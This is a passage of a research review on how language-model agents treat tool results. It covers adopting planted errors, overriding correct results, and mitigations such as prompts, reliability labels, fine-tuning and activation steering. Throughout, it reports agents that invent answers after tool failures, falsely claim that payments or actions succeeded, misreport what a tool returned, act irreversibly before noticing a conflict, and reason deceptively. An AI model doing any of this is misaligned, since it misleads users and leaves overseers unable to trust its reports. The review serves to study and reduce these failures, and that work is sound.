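| Wrong content | Adopted from a tool | Adopted from the user | Adopted from "Context" |
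|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Document summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Models adopted errors in search results and summaries no more often when they came from the tool than when they came from other sources. They adopted search errors somewhat more often when these appeared under the "Context" heading. Individual models varied. Gemma-4-31B adopted 83.7% of the search errors from a user and 66.0% from the tool, while gpt-oss-20b adopted slightly more from the tool. These results fit the general tendency to use whatever is in the context, described in the previous section.

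For code output, GPT-5.4 mini adopted 48.8% of the wrong numbers from the Python interpreter and none from the user. The instructions also differed, so this gap may not mean that models trust Python because it is a tool. With the tool, the prompt instructed the model to "Use the tool to solve the problem." The prompt for runs without a tool, which the user and context versions presumably shared, instructed it to solve the problem itself. A model that ignores the user's number and does the sum is then following instructions, and to some extent so is a model that reports what Python printed. Search showed no such gap, and its prompts did not differ in this way.

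Yang and colleagues note that the conditions varied in tool access and interaction structure. A model with an interpreter writes a program, receives no error message, and gets back what appears to be its code's output. That is a better reason to believe a number than a user's unsupported claim, regardless of how the message is labelled.

A cleaner experiment would keep the interpreter and the instructions and move only the wrong number into the user's message. The existing comparison shows that using an interpreter makes a model much more likely to accept a wrong number, but not whether the label, the instructions or the model's own code is responsible.

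### Noticing an error and passing it on

Many of the models that adopted a wrong result had noticed a problem. Nearly every model made more tool calls when the code output was corrupted than when it was correct. Simply repeating a calculation couldn't help much, because the software applied the same factor each time, so the second result appeared to confirm the first.

The full chains of thought of two Qwen3 reasoning models give more direct evidence. The models mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of the code runs in which they then gave the wrong number, and they mentioned the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of those runs. In the logarithm example, mentioning the correct value would mean writing down 7.047 and then answering 7.751. For search, they mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of the runs in which they adopted the error.

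The figures for other models are weaker evidence. GPT-5.4 mini and nano mentioned conflicts in only 4–15% of such runs, but OpenAI releases summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts. The code percentages for Gemini are based on three readable summaries for one model and five for the other. The judge model that read the reasoning also counted remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts, which may have inflated the Qwen figures. This doesn't affect the share of runs that mention the correct value.

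The models rarely told users about these doubts. Across search and code, 4.2% of the 25,659 answers containing the wrong content included a warning. Most of the warnings came from Muse Glimmer-30B, which gave one in about half of the search runs where it adopted the wrong content. Without that model, the share falls to 1.5%.

It is not clear why a model would write down the right number but give the wrong one as its answer. It may treat the disagreement as an error in its own arithmetic, which would be reasonable with a normal interpreter. It may interpret the instruction to use the tool as an instruction to report the tool's answer. Training that scores only the final answer also doesn't reward warnings about the disagreement. The prompts allowed such a warning, since they specified only the last line of the response.

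Agents can also carry on when two of their sources openly disagree. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary tasks with near-identical versions in which the agent should stop or ask. In one of these, a file's metadata gave its version as 2024 and the official registry gave 2025. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, compared with at most 25% for acting at random. The 59.5% figure also covers vague instructions and missing tools, and only 37% of the pairs depend on something the agent discovers by using its tools. Some agents noticed the problem only after doing something irreversible, such as cancelling a flight before finding there was no replacement.

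### Tools that make their own mistakes

Planted errors are easy to control, but they always target the answer. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) used a tool that makes many mistakes without tampering. The tool was a graph neural network, which classifies items in a network from their own features and their links to others. It assigned each paper in a citation network to one of 40 subjects. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B could ask it for a predicted subject, a score that flags predictions likely to be wrong, and the strength of the links to other papers.

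The agent's final answers matched the network's predictions 97.6–99.2% of the time. They almost always matched even for papers whose neighbours mostly belonged to other subjects, where the network was right only about 30% of the time. The agent could make six calls per paper, but in 83% of cases it made exactly one, accepting the predicted subject without requesting the score that might have shown that the prediction was unreliable.

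Agreeing with the network was still a good policy on average. Without a tool, the agent was right on 16%, 20% and 42% of the papers in three groups, while the network was right on 30%, 44% and 71%. Wang and Vemuri put the loss from deference at 12–22 percentage points, which is how much a perfect chooser would gain by taking the best answer for each paper from three agents: one with the network, one that could look up neighbouring papers' subjects, and one with no tool. Such a chooser would have to know the right answers in advance, and only a separate agent could do the lookup, so the figure doesn't measure options that the agent with the network turned down. The researchers estimate that the usual signs of uncertainty would recover at most about a third of the loss.

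Agreement with the network also rose with model size, from 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version to 98% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model lost accuracy when it departed from the network, so its disagreement reflected incompetence rather than scepticism. The result therefore may not contradict the finding by Yang and colleagues that larger models generally adopt fewer errors. All the models compared came from one older family and were instructed to consult the tools before answering.

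Natural errors did much less harm in *ToolGate* (2026), which studies agents that use tools to answer questions about images. The researchers made the agent commit to an answer before and after each call. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before the call and then received a wrong tool result. It switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those cases (13.9%). Many natural errors probably concern a detail that doesn't decide the answer. When the researchers instead told an agent that an object in the picture was absent, its belief that the object was there fell sharply.

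### Worse than having no tool

An agent that adopts errors from its tools may still do better with them than without them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They kept the prompt, the available actions and the number of steps the same, and varied only whether the tools returned correct text, misleading text or no evidence. The main test was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The score, out of 100, measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one.

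| Test on Qwen2.5-7B | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct search results | 44.8 |
| One early misleading result, then correct ones | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Wrong passages on the same topic throughout | 9.5 |
| Passages from the wrong pages throughout | 4.7 |

Persistently misleading results were therefore worse than none. GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, scored 65.8 with correct results, 52.7 with no evidence and 2.8 with passages from the wrong pages. A small trial with a calculator and school mathematics problems showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 83% with correct results, 52% with none and 14% with wrong ones. These scores measure how much wrong results reduce performance, but not how often models adopt them, because an agent that runs out of steps without answering also scores zero.

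*When Tools Fail* introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark with both explicit and silent tool failures. Nearly all the models did worse when tools failed, and performance dropped most sharply when tools returned wrong content with no sign of an error. The paper attributes this to excessive trust in corrupted results.

### Why some agents recover

The results in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* look far more encouraging. The paper took HotpotQA runs in which an agent had reached the right answer, replaced one tool result the answer depended on, and let the agent continue from that point with unaltered tools. It did this 3,175 times with three models and six kinds of alteration. Of the judged runs, 87.5% still ended in the correct answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%.

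The main difference from the search test by Yang and colleagues is that the call after the first error returned the truth here, whereas every later search in their test returned the same wrong answer. The table above supports this explanation because it compares both situations with the same model and questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when correct results followed an early misleading one, and no more than 9.5 when the misleading results continued.

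Other differences between the two designs also favour recovery. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started only from successful runs, so the agent could answer every question with working tools. An agent on HotpotQA also collects several facts, and the altered one may clash with the others or turn out to be unnecessary, whereas Yang and colleagues altered the answer itself. Their adoption rate also counts only answers that contain the planted error, while a recovery rate counts every wrong answer as a failure.

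An agent can recover from a wrong tool result without detecting it. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant results but usually missed wrong results that were fluently written. Suppose the bank's tool wrongly returns €1,240.50, and the assistant looks up the balance again and gets €124.05. The assistant may give the customer the newer, correct figure without mentioning that the bank's system returned two different balances.

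How long a fault lasts is therefore at least as important as how convincing it is. A brief glitch may disappear with the next lookup, while an outdated database returns the same wrong balance every time, and each lookup seems to confirm the last. Models also differ in how many bad results they can tolerate. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that corrupting only the first search result caused much of the damage to Qwen2.5-7B's performance, while GPT-4o coped well with one bad result and its performance collapsed only when the bad results continued. Even when a model recovers fully, it corrects only its final answer. If an assistant sends the rent before the second lookup, learning the right balance won't reverse the payment.

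### Correct results that replace reasoning

Relying on tools can cause problems even when every tool result is correct. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) introduces PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition mathematics problems for which Python is useful but not enough. The paper coins the term *tool-induced myopia* for cases in which access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. Using code for a hard calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also supplies the argument.

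One of their examples asks for the minimum of

$$\frac{a}{b^3+4}+\frac{b}{c^3+4}+\frac{c}{d^3+4}+\frac{d}{a^3+4}$$

when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are non-negative and add up to 4. Setting all four to 1 gives 0.8, but setting two neighbouring variables to 2 and the others to 0 gives 2/3, which is the minimum. The model without tools looked for critical points inside the permitted region and then examined its boundary. With Python, it tried some patterns and random values, found nothing below 2/3, and declared that this was the minimum. Both answers are correct, but the second rests on a search that could have missed a smaller value. The first solution has a gap of its own, at least as the paper prints it, because it considers only the symmetric point in the interior.

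The researchers compared seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 of the problems. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.6% to 43.3%, and o4-mini gained 19.3 points. Reasoning got slightly worse by their measures. Among correctly answered problems, solutions written with the interpreter left out 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, compared with 45.9% without it. A judge model compared the two solutions and chose the one written without the interpreter 52.4% of the time.

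These average differences are small and didn't appear in every model. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with tools, by 58.6% to 41.3%. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the seven models, and grading against a reference solution can penalise a valid proof that takes another route. The preprint also reports myopia in about 55% of the high-risk solutions the researchers checked by hand, but they chose those solutions because their measures suggested a problem, so the figure isn't an estimate of how common myopia is.

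The more often a model called the interpreter, the less coherent its reasoning was. The calls may not be the cause, since harder problems may both require more calls and produce worse reasoning. Still, the example shows why a correct final answer is weak evidence that a model has used its tools well. A model that stops reasoning once the code returns a plausible number also skips the work that might have shown the number was wrong.

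## When models reject, replace or invent tool results

Models sometimes replace a tool's result, or invent one when the tool returns nothing. The bank's assistant might receive the customer's true balance and report a different figure, or receive an error message and report a balance anyway. A habit of copying results into answers can't explain either failure, because a model that simply believed its tools would report the true balance in the first case and have no balance to report in the second.

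### When memory and tool disagree

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, looked for disagreements between a model's memory and its tools that arise without any tampering. They gave seven models questions from five standard benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. They told each model to answer every question twice, once using only its own memory and once using only external tools and describing how it used them. They discarded responses that broke these instructions and, when the two answers differed, asked the model to resolve the conflict.

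They then measured two kinds of wrong choice. *Memory bias* is the share of cases in which the model's final answer was wrong although the tool-based answer was right, and *tool bias* is the share in which the final answer was wrong although the model's answer from memory was right.

| Model | Answers differ | Only the tool-based answer is right | Only the memory answer is right | Memory bias | Tool bias |
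|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 41.9% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 41.3% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 40.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 37.3% | 35.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 24.5% | 0.1% |
| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 16.4% | 0.2% |

A model that always accepted its tools' results would have a memory bias of 0% and a tool bias of 100%. GPT-4o scored about 42% on both, so it chose the wrong source roughly two times in five, whether its memory or the tool was right. That is slightly better than chance and shows no general preference for either source. The next three models in the table had similar results.

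The results for the last three models are harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these models draw almost entirely on memory, but that would give them a memory bias near 100%, and theirs range from 16% to 51%. Ignoring the tools would often have been sensible. Groq-Llama-3 8B answered 1.2% of the questions correctly only with its tools and 38.1% correctly only from memory. A working calculator wouldn't do so badly, so the model probably misused its tools. The description of the setup doesn't name the tools, and a model that has to describe its own tool use could have made some of it up.

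Conflicts were most common in mathematics and science and least common in the humanities. On arithmetic and algorithmic tasks the two answers often differed more than 70% of the time, compared with 30–40% for common-sense reasoning. These figures don't measure which source the model then chose. The overall average is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 49.8% but the seven rates in its table average 39.9%. All seven models are now old, but the study is still useful because its conflicts arose naturally and it found models abandoning correct tool results as well as correct memories.

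### Dates beyond the training data

A model's knowledge stops where its training data ends, but people keep using it for months or years afterwards. A tool that returns today's date or recent news will therefore often contradict what the model learned in training.

In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025), the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and it denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, Gemini accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed the details that it claimed gave them away. He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. After he turned it on, Gemini looked up the headlines, agreed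 that it was 2025 and apologised.

Gemini rejected search results that came from a user, but accepted the same news when its own tool returned it. So the case is poor evidence that models disbelieve their tools, and if anything it suggests the opposite. It doesn't show that a tool result is more persuasive in itself, because the live tool also let Gemini choose its own queries and compare what it found. It was also only one conversation, which Karpathy described as amusing rather than as a test.

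Gemini could also doubt results from its own search tool. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 2026), a regular user of Gemini 3.0 Pro published extracts from its reasoning. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model wrote that news snippets dated 2026 looked like "alternate reality or satire", then correctly named Pete Hegseth. When asked about the vice president, it called its search results "almost certainly simulated" but decided to answer as if they were current. The user reports that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after much wasted reasoning. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) describes a similar case without a search, in which the model treated a nonfiction article about 2025 as a "purely fictional scenario" while editing it.

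In the previous section, some Qwen3 models wrote the correct value in their reasoning but then gave the tool's wrong value as their answer. Gemini mostly answered correctly despite wrong reasoning. In both cases, the answer followed the tool rather than the reasoning, so a model's stated disbelief in a result doesn't reliably predict what the model will do with it.

A Gemini 2.5 user described the same problem in April 2025, in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). The model had blamed dates in 2025 on a faulty clock in the user's computer. When the user challenged it, the model apologised and added that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now". Some mistakes about dates don't come from disbelief. In Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied that 2027 was next year, correctly gave the current date as 15 January 2026, and then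 corrected itself, so it evidently had the right date even though its answer began with the wrong word.

The clearest examples of replaced results come from *57 Is Actually 15*, a home experiment by the developer Seuros. He rigged a calculator to return 57 for 10 + 5 and 242 for 100 × 2, and the model reported 15 and 200. When later asked to recall the results, it repeated 15 and 200 but added that the tool had returned 57 and 242. He also rigged a clock to return "Monday, November 26, 2153". The model reported Monday, November 26, 2024, though that day was a Tuesday. It had taken the weekday from the tool and the year from its training. The actual year was 2025, as he had set the clock 128 years ahead.

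These are anecdotes about Llama 3.1 8B and other small models that the developer ran himself, and he doesn't report how often the replacement happened. He adds that large hosted models don't do this as blatantly. The model was also right to reject the calculator's answer of 57, but it wrongly presented 15 as the tool's result, which hid the broken tool from the user.

### Inventing an answer after a fault

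A tool can also fail without giving the model a complete answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studies what agents do then, using a test environment with real files, small working databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Some errors were genuine, such as when the operating system denied access to a file. Others came from software that intercepted a call and returned the error the real component would have returned.

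Each of the 30 tasks needed two to seven tool calls. Every task had a known correct answer and a second way to reach it that avoided the faulty call. Some of the nine fault types, such as a locked database, cleared up half the time when the agent tried again, while others, such as a denied permission, never did. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with faults, and a separate model compared each final answer with the correct one.

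| Fault | Fabricated answer | Failure reported, or no answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial or altered data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program stopped with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
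| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Overall, 17.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 18.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku reached the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model that recovers well from faults isn't always honest about them. The type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%, so most of the variation must come from something else, such as the task or chance.

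"Fabricated" here covers both adopting a wrong result and inventing one. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was 48,750. It adopted a wrong result, much like the agents in the previous section, and such cases probably make up most of the 38.3% for partial data. The runs with denied permission are better evidence of invention, because the agent received an explicit refusal and no data from that call. In 15.3% of those runs, the agent still stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

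The researchers kept the point of failure the same and changed only the text that the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, in 19.8% after a valid but empty result and in 16.0% after an explicit statement that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek showed the largest difference, with a rate of 25% after partial data and 0% after the explicit statement. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 37% and 33%, so the explicit statement made little difference.

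The agents fabricated less when they wrote out their reasoning before acting. Without that step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Agents that would have reported a failure apparently gave a wrong answer instead.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested models that had no other way to find an answer when a tool failed. Each question asked for one exact value from an invented company system, such as an account balance. The model had to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model tested, responded dishonestly to 14.1% of 688 questions when instructed to base its answer on the tool's value. Nearly all of these responses stated a value that the result couldn't support. The rest gave no value but gave a false reason for leaving it out, such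 as a policy that didn't exist.

The fabrication rate depended heavily on whether the tool reported its own failure. After a timeout or a server error, it was 0%. When the status read "ok" but the value was missing or unusable, it ranged from 3.5% for results that were cut short to 45.3% for results with a redaction mark in place of the value. The highest figure needs some care, because Sethi and colleagues also counted an answer as fabrication if it merely repeated the unusable text. An assistant that tells a customer her balance is "#Zx!!" has failed her, but she will notice the error, which she couldn't do if the assistant invented a balance of $4,182.30.

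Gemini never misreported a clearly signalled failure, while the agents in the test by Kaynar and colleagues fabricated after 15.3% of denied permissions. The two tests used different models and different tasks. An agent with several files and databases can put together an answer from whatever it can still read, and that answer may be wrong, whereas a model that has asked one tool for one account balance has no other data to use.

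### Claiming actions that never happened

The bank's assistant can also be wrong about what it has done. If the transfer function rejects a payment but the assistant tells the customer that her rent is on its way, she has no figure to question and may not find out until her landlord tells her.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) measured how often models report that an unavailable action or task succeeded. People labelled 3,600 responses from six models. Under the baseline instructions, 22.8% of responses contained such a claim, even though the failure could be visible in the model's context. A false report of success may be easier to produce than a false account balance, because the model doesn't have to make up any details to say "the transfer went through".

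A model may also report the result of a call that the harness never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) traces many such reports to how the model and the harness interacted. In this test, the model wrote tool calls and answers as ordinary text, labelled "Action:" and "Final Answer:". The harness had no marker for stopping the model after a call, so the model could write both before the call ran. The harness then accepted the final answer and ended the run without executing the call. In one set of runs, commercial models finished 469 times without an executed call. In 462 of these, the model had written an action and a final answer together, and the answer stated the result it expected.

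The rate of fabricated tool use in these runs ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The interface also affected how often Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls, which it did in 61% of runs with this harness and 93.5% with native function calling, where the call has its own format.

Once a model has written a call to `get_balance` with an account number, a balance is a likely continuation, whether or not any software has read the call. If the harness doesn't interrupt to insert the real result, the model writes one itself. It then treats the call as executed, even though its context contains no tool result, which would be the only sign of execution. A model could in principle check for that result before it answers.

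Sometimes a model invents a tool result without writing a call. In *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a small private test, Qwen3 32B had no tools and was asked about Apple's share price. In its chain of thought, it mentioned a tool called `get_stock_price`, "checked" whether it was available and concluded that it was. It then gave the price as $193.67. The test made 148 runs with five models, but only 6 to 14 for each condition. The author writes that Qwen3 failed and the Llama models passed, but Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout falsely claimed tool use at the same rate, 16.7%. The test shows that a model can invent a tool result, but it has too few runs to rank the models.

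*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with a tool that could settle each question and instructions not to guess. In 33 of 512 first responses, the model still presented a claim as established when nothing it had seen supported it. When the researchers supplied the missing evidence at the exact point where each claim arose, the model corrected itself in all 33 cases, so its failure was in not calling the tool to get that evidence. A Gemma 4 model in the same test called the tool every time and made no unsupported claims.

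A model may also claim to have done work it can't do. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to execute code exactly as written and report the result. They argue that hallucinations and deliberate lies are hard to tell apart in older models, but that reasoning models' chains of thought often reveal an intention to deceive. They suspect the cause is deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches models to reason about written rules, but they also suggest other explanations. The chain of thought alone can't settle the question. Qwen3's reasoning about the share price contained a false belief about its tools and no plan to mislead anyone, yet the user received the same kind of false answer.

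Developers have begun to report these behaviours in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a case study entitled "Misrepresenting tool results". Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 is markedly more honest in agentic work and much less likely than its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported. This is the company's own assessment, and unreported flaws in code are only one form of the problem.

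### What might decide between acceptance and rejection

None of these studies set out to explain both why models accept tool results and why they reject them, so any general account is an inference. The earlier calculation about disagreements between a model and its tool is a possible starting point. It compared the tool's reliability with the model's, but for a single question, the plausibility of each answer before the call also matters.

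A model shouldn't accept a calculator's answer of 57 for 10 + 5, even if the calculator is usually very reliable. For a bank balance, the model has no strong answer of its own, so it has little reason to reject the result. The cases in between fit the same pattern. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models rejected most results with an impossible sign and accepted many of ordinary size. Agents also used a partial table more readily than they invented data after a refusal.

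Gemini's trouble with dates seems to come from misjudging which dates were plausible before it saw any search results. A model with training data up to 2024 is probably running in 2025 or later, since nobody can use it before its training ends. Gemini's reasoning instead treated the last year in its data as the present and every later date as suspicious. The clock that returned 2153 is a different case, because a fault was by far the more likely explanation.

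Strength of belief and plausibility can't fully explain whether a model accepts a tool result. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) planted a false code in an artificial task for Claude Opus 5. The model adopted the code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the result was also labelled as unchecked. When the first condition was repeated four days later, the model adopted the code in 7 of 24 trials. In a further experiment, it adopted the code in 57 of 60 trials from a tool result and in all 60 from announced text in the prompt. The wording and layout around a claim seem to matter a great deal, and the same model may accept a result at one time and reject it at another.

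Pressure to finish is the usual explanation for invented answers, but the evidence for it is mixed. If pressure built up as an agent tried and failed, the agents that retried most should fabricate most. Kaynar and colleagues instead found that agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs with at most one retry of a visibly failing call, and in 7.0% of runs with three or more. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because runs with partial data had many fabrications but no visible failure to retry, so they were counted in the first group. For denied permissions and missing logins alone, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried, which still counts against a gradual build-up.

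Constant pressure to give some answer remains a possible explanation. Sethi and colleagues found their highest rate of dishonesty, 24.7%, with the standard instructions from CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. Those instructions contained the firmest demand for a final answer, but the test used a different procedure from most of the others, so the comparison is only suggestive. Training could create the same pressure, because rewarding only correct answers also encourages guessing. A model trained this way would be inclined to guess from the first failed call, which would fit the flat rates after a refusal.

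## Getting models to check what tools return

Models often use a tool result even when they have some reason to doubt it. Some Qwen3 models wrote down the correct number before reporting the tool's wrong one, so a reminder, a label or some extra training might be enough to change the answer. Yang and colleagues tried all of these on the tests described earlier, and other researchers have put the check outside the model. Assessing each measure requires knowing how much less often models adopt wrong results, and how much accuracy falls when the tool is right.

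### Instructions in the prompt

Yang and colleagues wrote three instructions and added them, one at a time, to the prompts of six models. With *compare*, the model had to weigh the result against what it already knew and base its answer on that comparison. With *verify*, the model had to make one substantially different check, such as searching for contrary evidence or doing the calculation another way, but only if the result conflicted with its knowledge or with the task. With *disclose*, it had to tell the user about any competing claims and say which one it had used.

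| Instruction | Search: adoption / accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption / accuracy | Code: adoption / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

Adoption is measured on wrong results and accuracy on correct ones. Verify has the best balance, since it lowered adoption for all three tools and barely lowered accuracy. It helped much more with code than with search, probably because both tools repeated their planted errors, which left the model to check results itself. A model can redo a sum but can only check a fact against its memory. With verify, adoption fell from 21.6% to 8.0% for additions, but only from 66.6% to 58.7% for logarithms. On the real web, where usually only some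 pages are wrong, a follow-up search might work better than it did here.

The effect of Verify varied widely between models. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of wrong code output from 60.4% to 31.3% but left Gemma-4-31B's at about 20%. It raised Qwen3-30B's adoption of wrong summaries from 42.2% to 49.1%.

In search, compare reduced adoption more than verify did, but its adoption rate overstates the effect. The instruction changed how often the wrong answer reached the model, and so which runs counted towards the rate. On the same questions, adoption fell by 5.3 points with compare and 4.0 with verify. Nearly all of compare's accuracy loss in search came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. That model apparently stopped searching on many questions. When the search results were wrong, the planted answer reached it in 204 of 418 runs, compared with about 378 without the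 instruction.

In a study of agents whose tools failed, Kaynar and colleagues tried a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3% of runs to 13.7%, and correct answers barely changed. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after a denied permission but rose slightly after partial data, from 38% to 40%. This is because an agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies.

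In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues also got only modest gains from a warning that tools may be unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B failed more often in runs where it used more hedging words after its first search, so a model that sounds doubtful may still follow a misleading result.

### Labels on results

A search provider could instead attach information about where a result came from or how reliable it is. Yang and colleagues added such labels to their wrong search results and told the models to consider them. The labels were source names (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X), reliability scores (0.10, 0.50 or 0.95) or reliability ratings ("Low" or "High").

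Which source was named made little difference, with average adoption ranging from 71.1% for X to 72.4% for Wikipedia. The label "Low" reduced adoption the most, and did so in all six models, but the average was still 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for "High" and 75.4% for no label. Average adoption was 71.5% with a score of 0.10 and 73.7% with a score of 0.95, a gap that could be chance given how many comparisons the researchers made. Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a clear effect.

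A "Low" label may have so little effect because it doesn't supply a better answer, and a model that can't answer the question itself may reasonably use a doubtful source instead of guessing. This can't be the whole explanation, though. These six models could answer about half of the questions without searching, so an adoption rate of 70% must include many questions they could have got right. The label may also have been unclear to the models, because the prompt didn't define it.

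The labelled results were all wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often a "Low" label would lead a model to reject a correct result. Someone also has to know which results deserve the label, and the label helps only if the harness or another trusted party writes it.

### Further training

Yang and colleagues tried four training recipes on three open-weight models. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 194 transcripts with correct search results. The second added 64 transcripts in which a model resisted a wrong result. The third was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses to the same wrong result and makes the one that resists it more likely relative to the one that adopts it. The fourth was GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. The table gives the change in adoption, then the change in accuracy with correct results, in percentage points.

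| Training | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Fine-tuning with resistance added | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| DPO | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| GRPO | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Only DPO lowered adoption in every model, and the drop was larger than chance could easily explain only for Qwen3-30B. The large rises for gpt-oss-20b may be due more to the training data than to fine-tuning in general. Qwen3-30B produced the transcripts, so gpt-oss-20b was learning to imitate another model, and its accuracy with correct results fell too. The datasets were also small.

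A fifth recipe, distillation, trained Gemma-4-12B to match a teacher model's probabilities on Gemma's own answers. Adoption rose from 79.1% to 80.6–82.2%, and accuracy when the search results were correct fell from 93.1% to 58.6–73.0%. Gemma saw the planted answer in at most 180 of 418 runs, down from 359. It seems to have learned to search less, without becoming more critical of what it found.

Training may do more to improve a model's stated confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* found that web search makes agents severely overconfident, whereas a code interpreter can bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. The paper's training method also brought the two closer, including on noisy web searches and in mathematics. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy could at least warn the user about a doubtful answer, even if it still adopted the tool's result.

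### Reading and changing activations

Yang and colleagues used linear probes to separate correct from corrupted Python results. A linear probe takes a model's activations, the numbers that represent each token at each layer, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. The probes achieved AUROC values of 0.993 to 1.000. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. The researchers included only runs in which the model went on to accept the number it received, so the activations differed even when the model used the wrong result.

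Steering tests whether changing the activations also changes the behaviour. The researchers took the average difference between activations after corrupted and correct results, and added some of it back while the model was writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g\, v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the direction from correct to corrupted results, $g$ is the average distance between the two along $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ makes a result look more like a corrupted one to the rest of the model, and a negative $\alpha$ more like a correct one. The table covers 100 problems that the researchers did not use to find $v$.

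| Model | $\alpha$ | Adopted the wrong result | Right answer despite the wrong result | Right answer with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | −0.25 | 86% | 3% | not measured |
| | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| | +0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| | +1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.25 | 46% | 31% | not measured |
| | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
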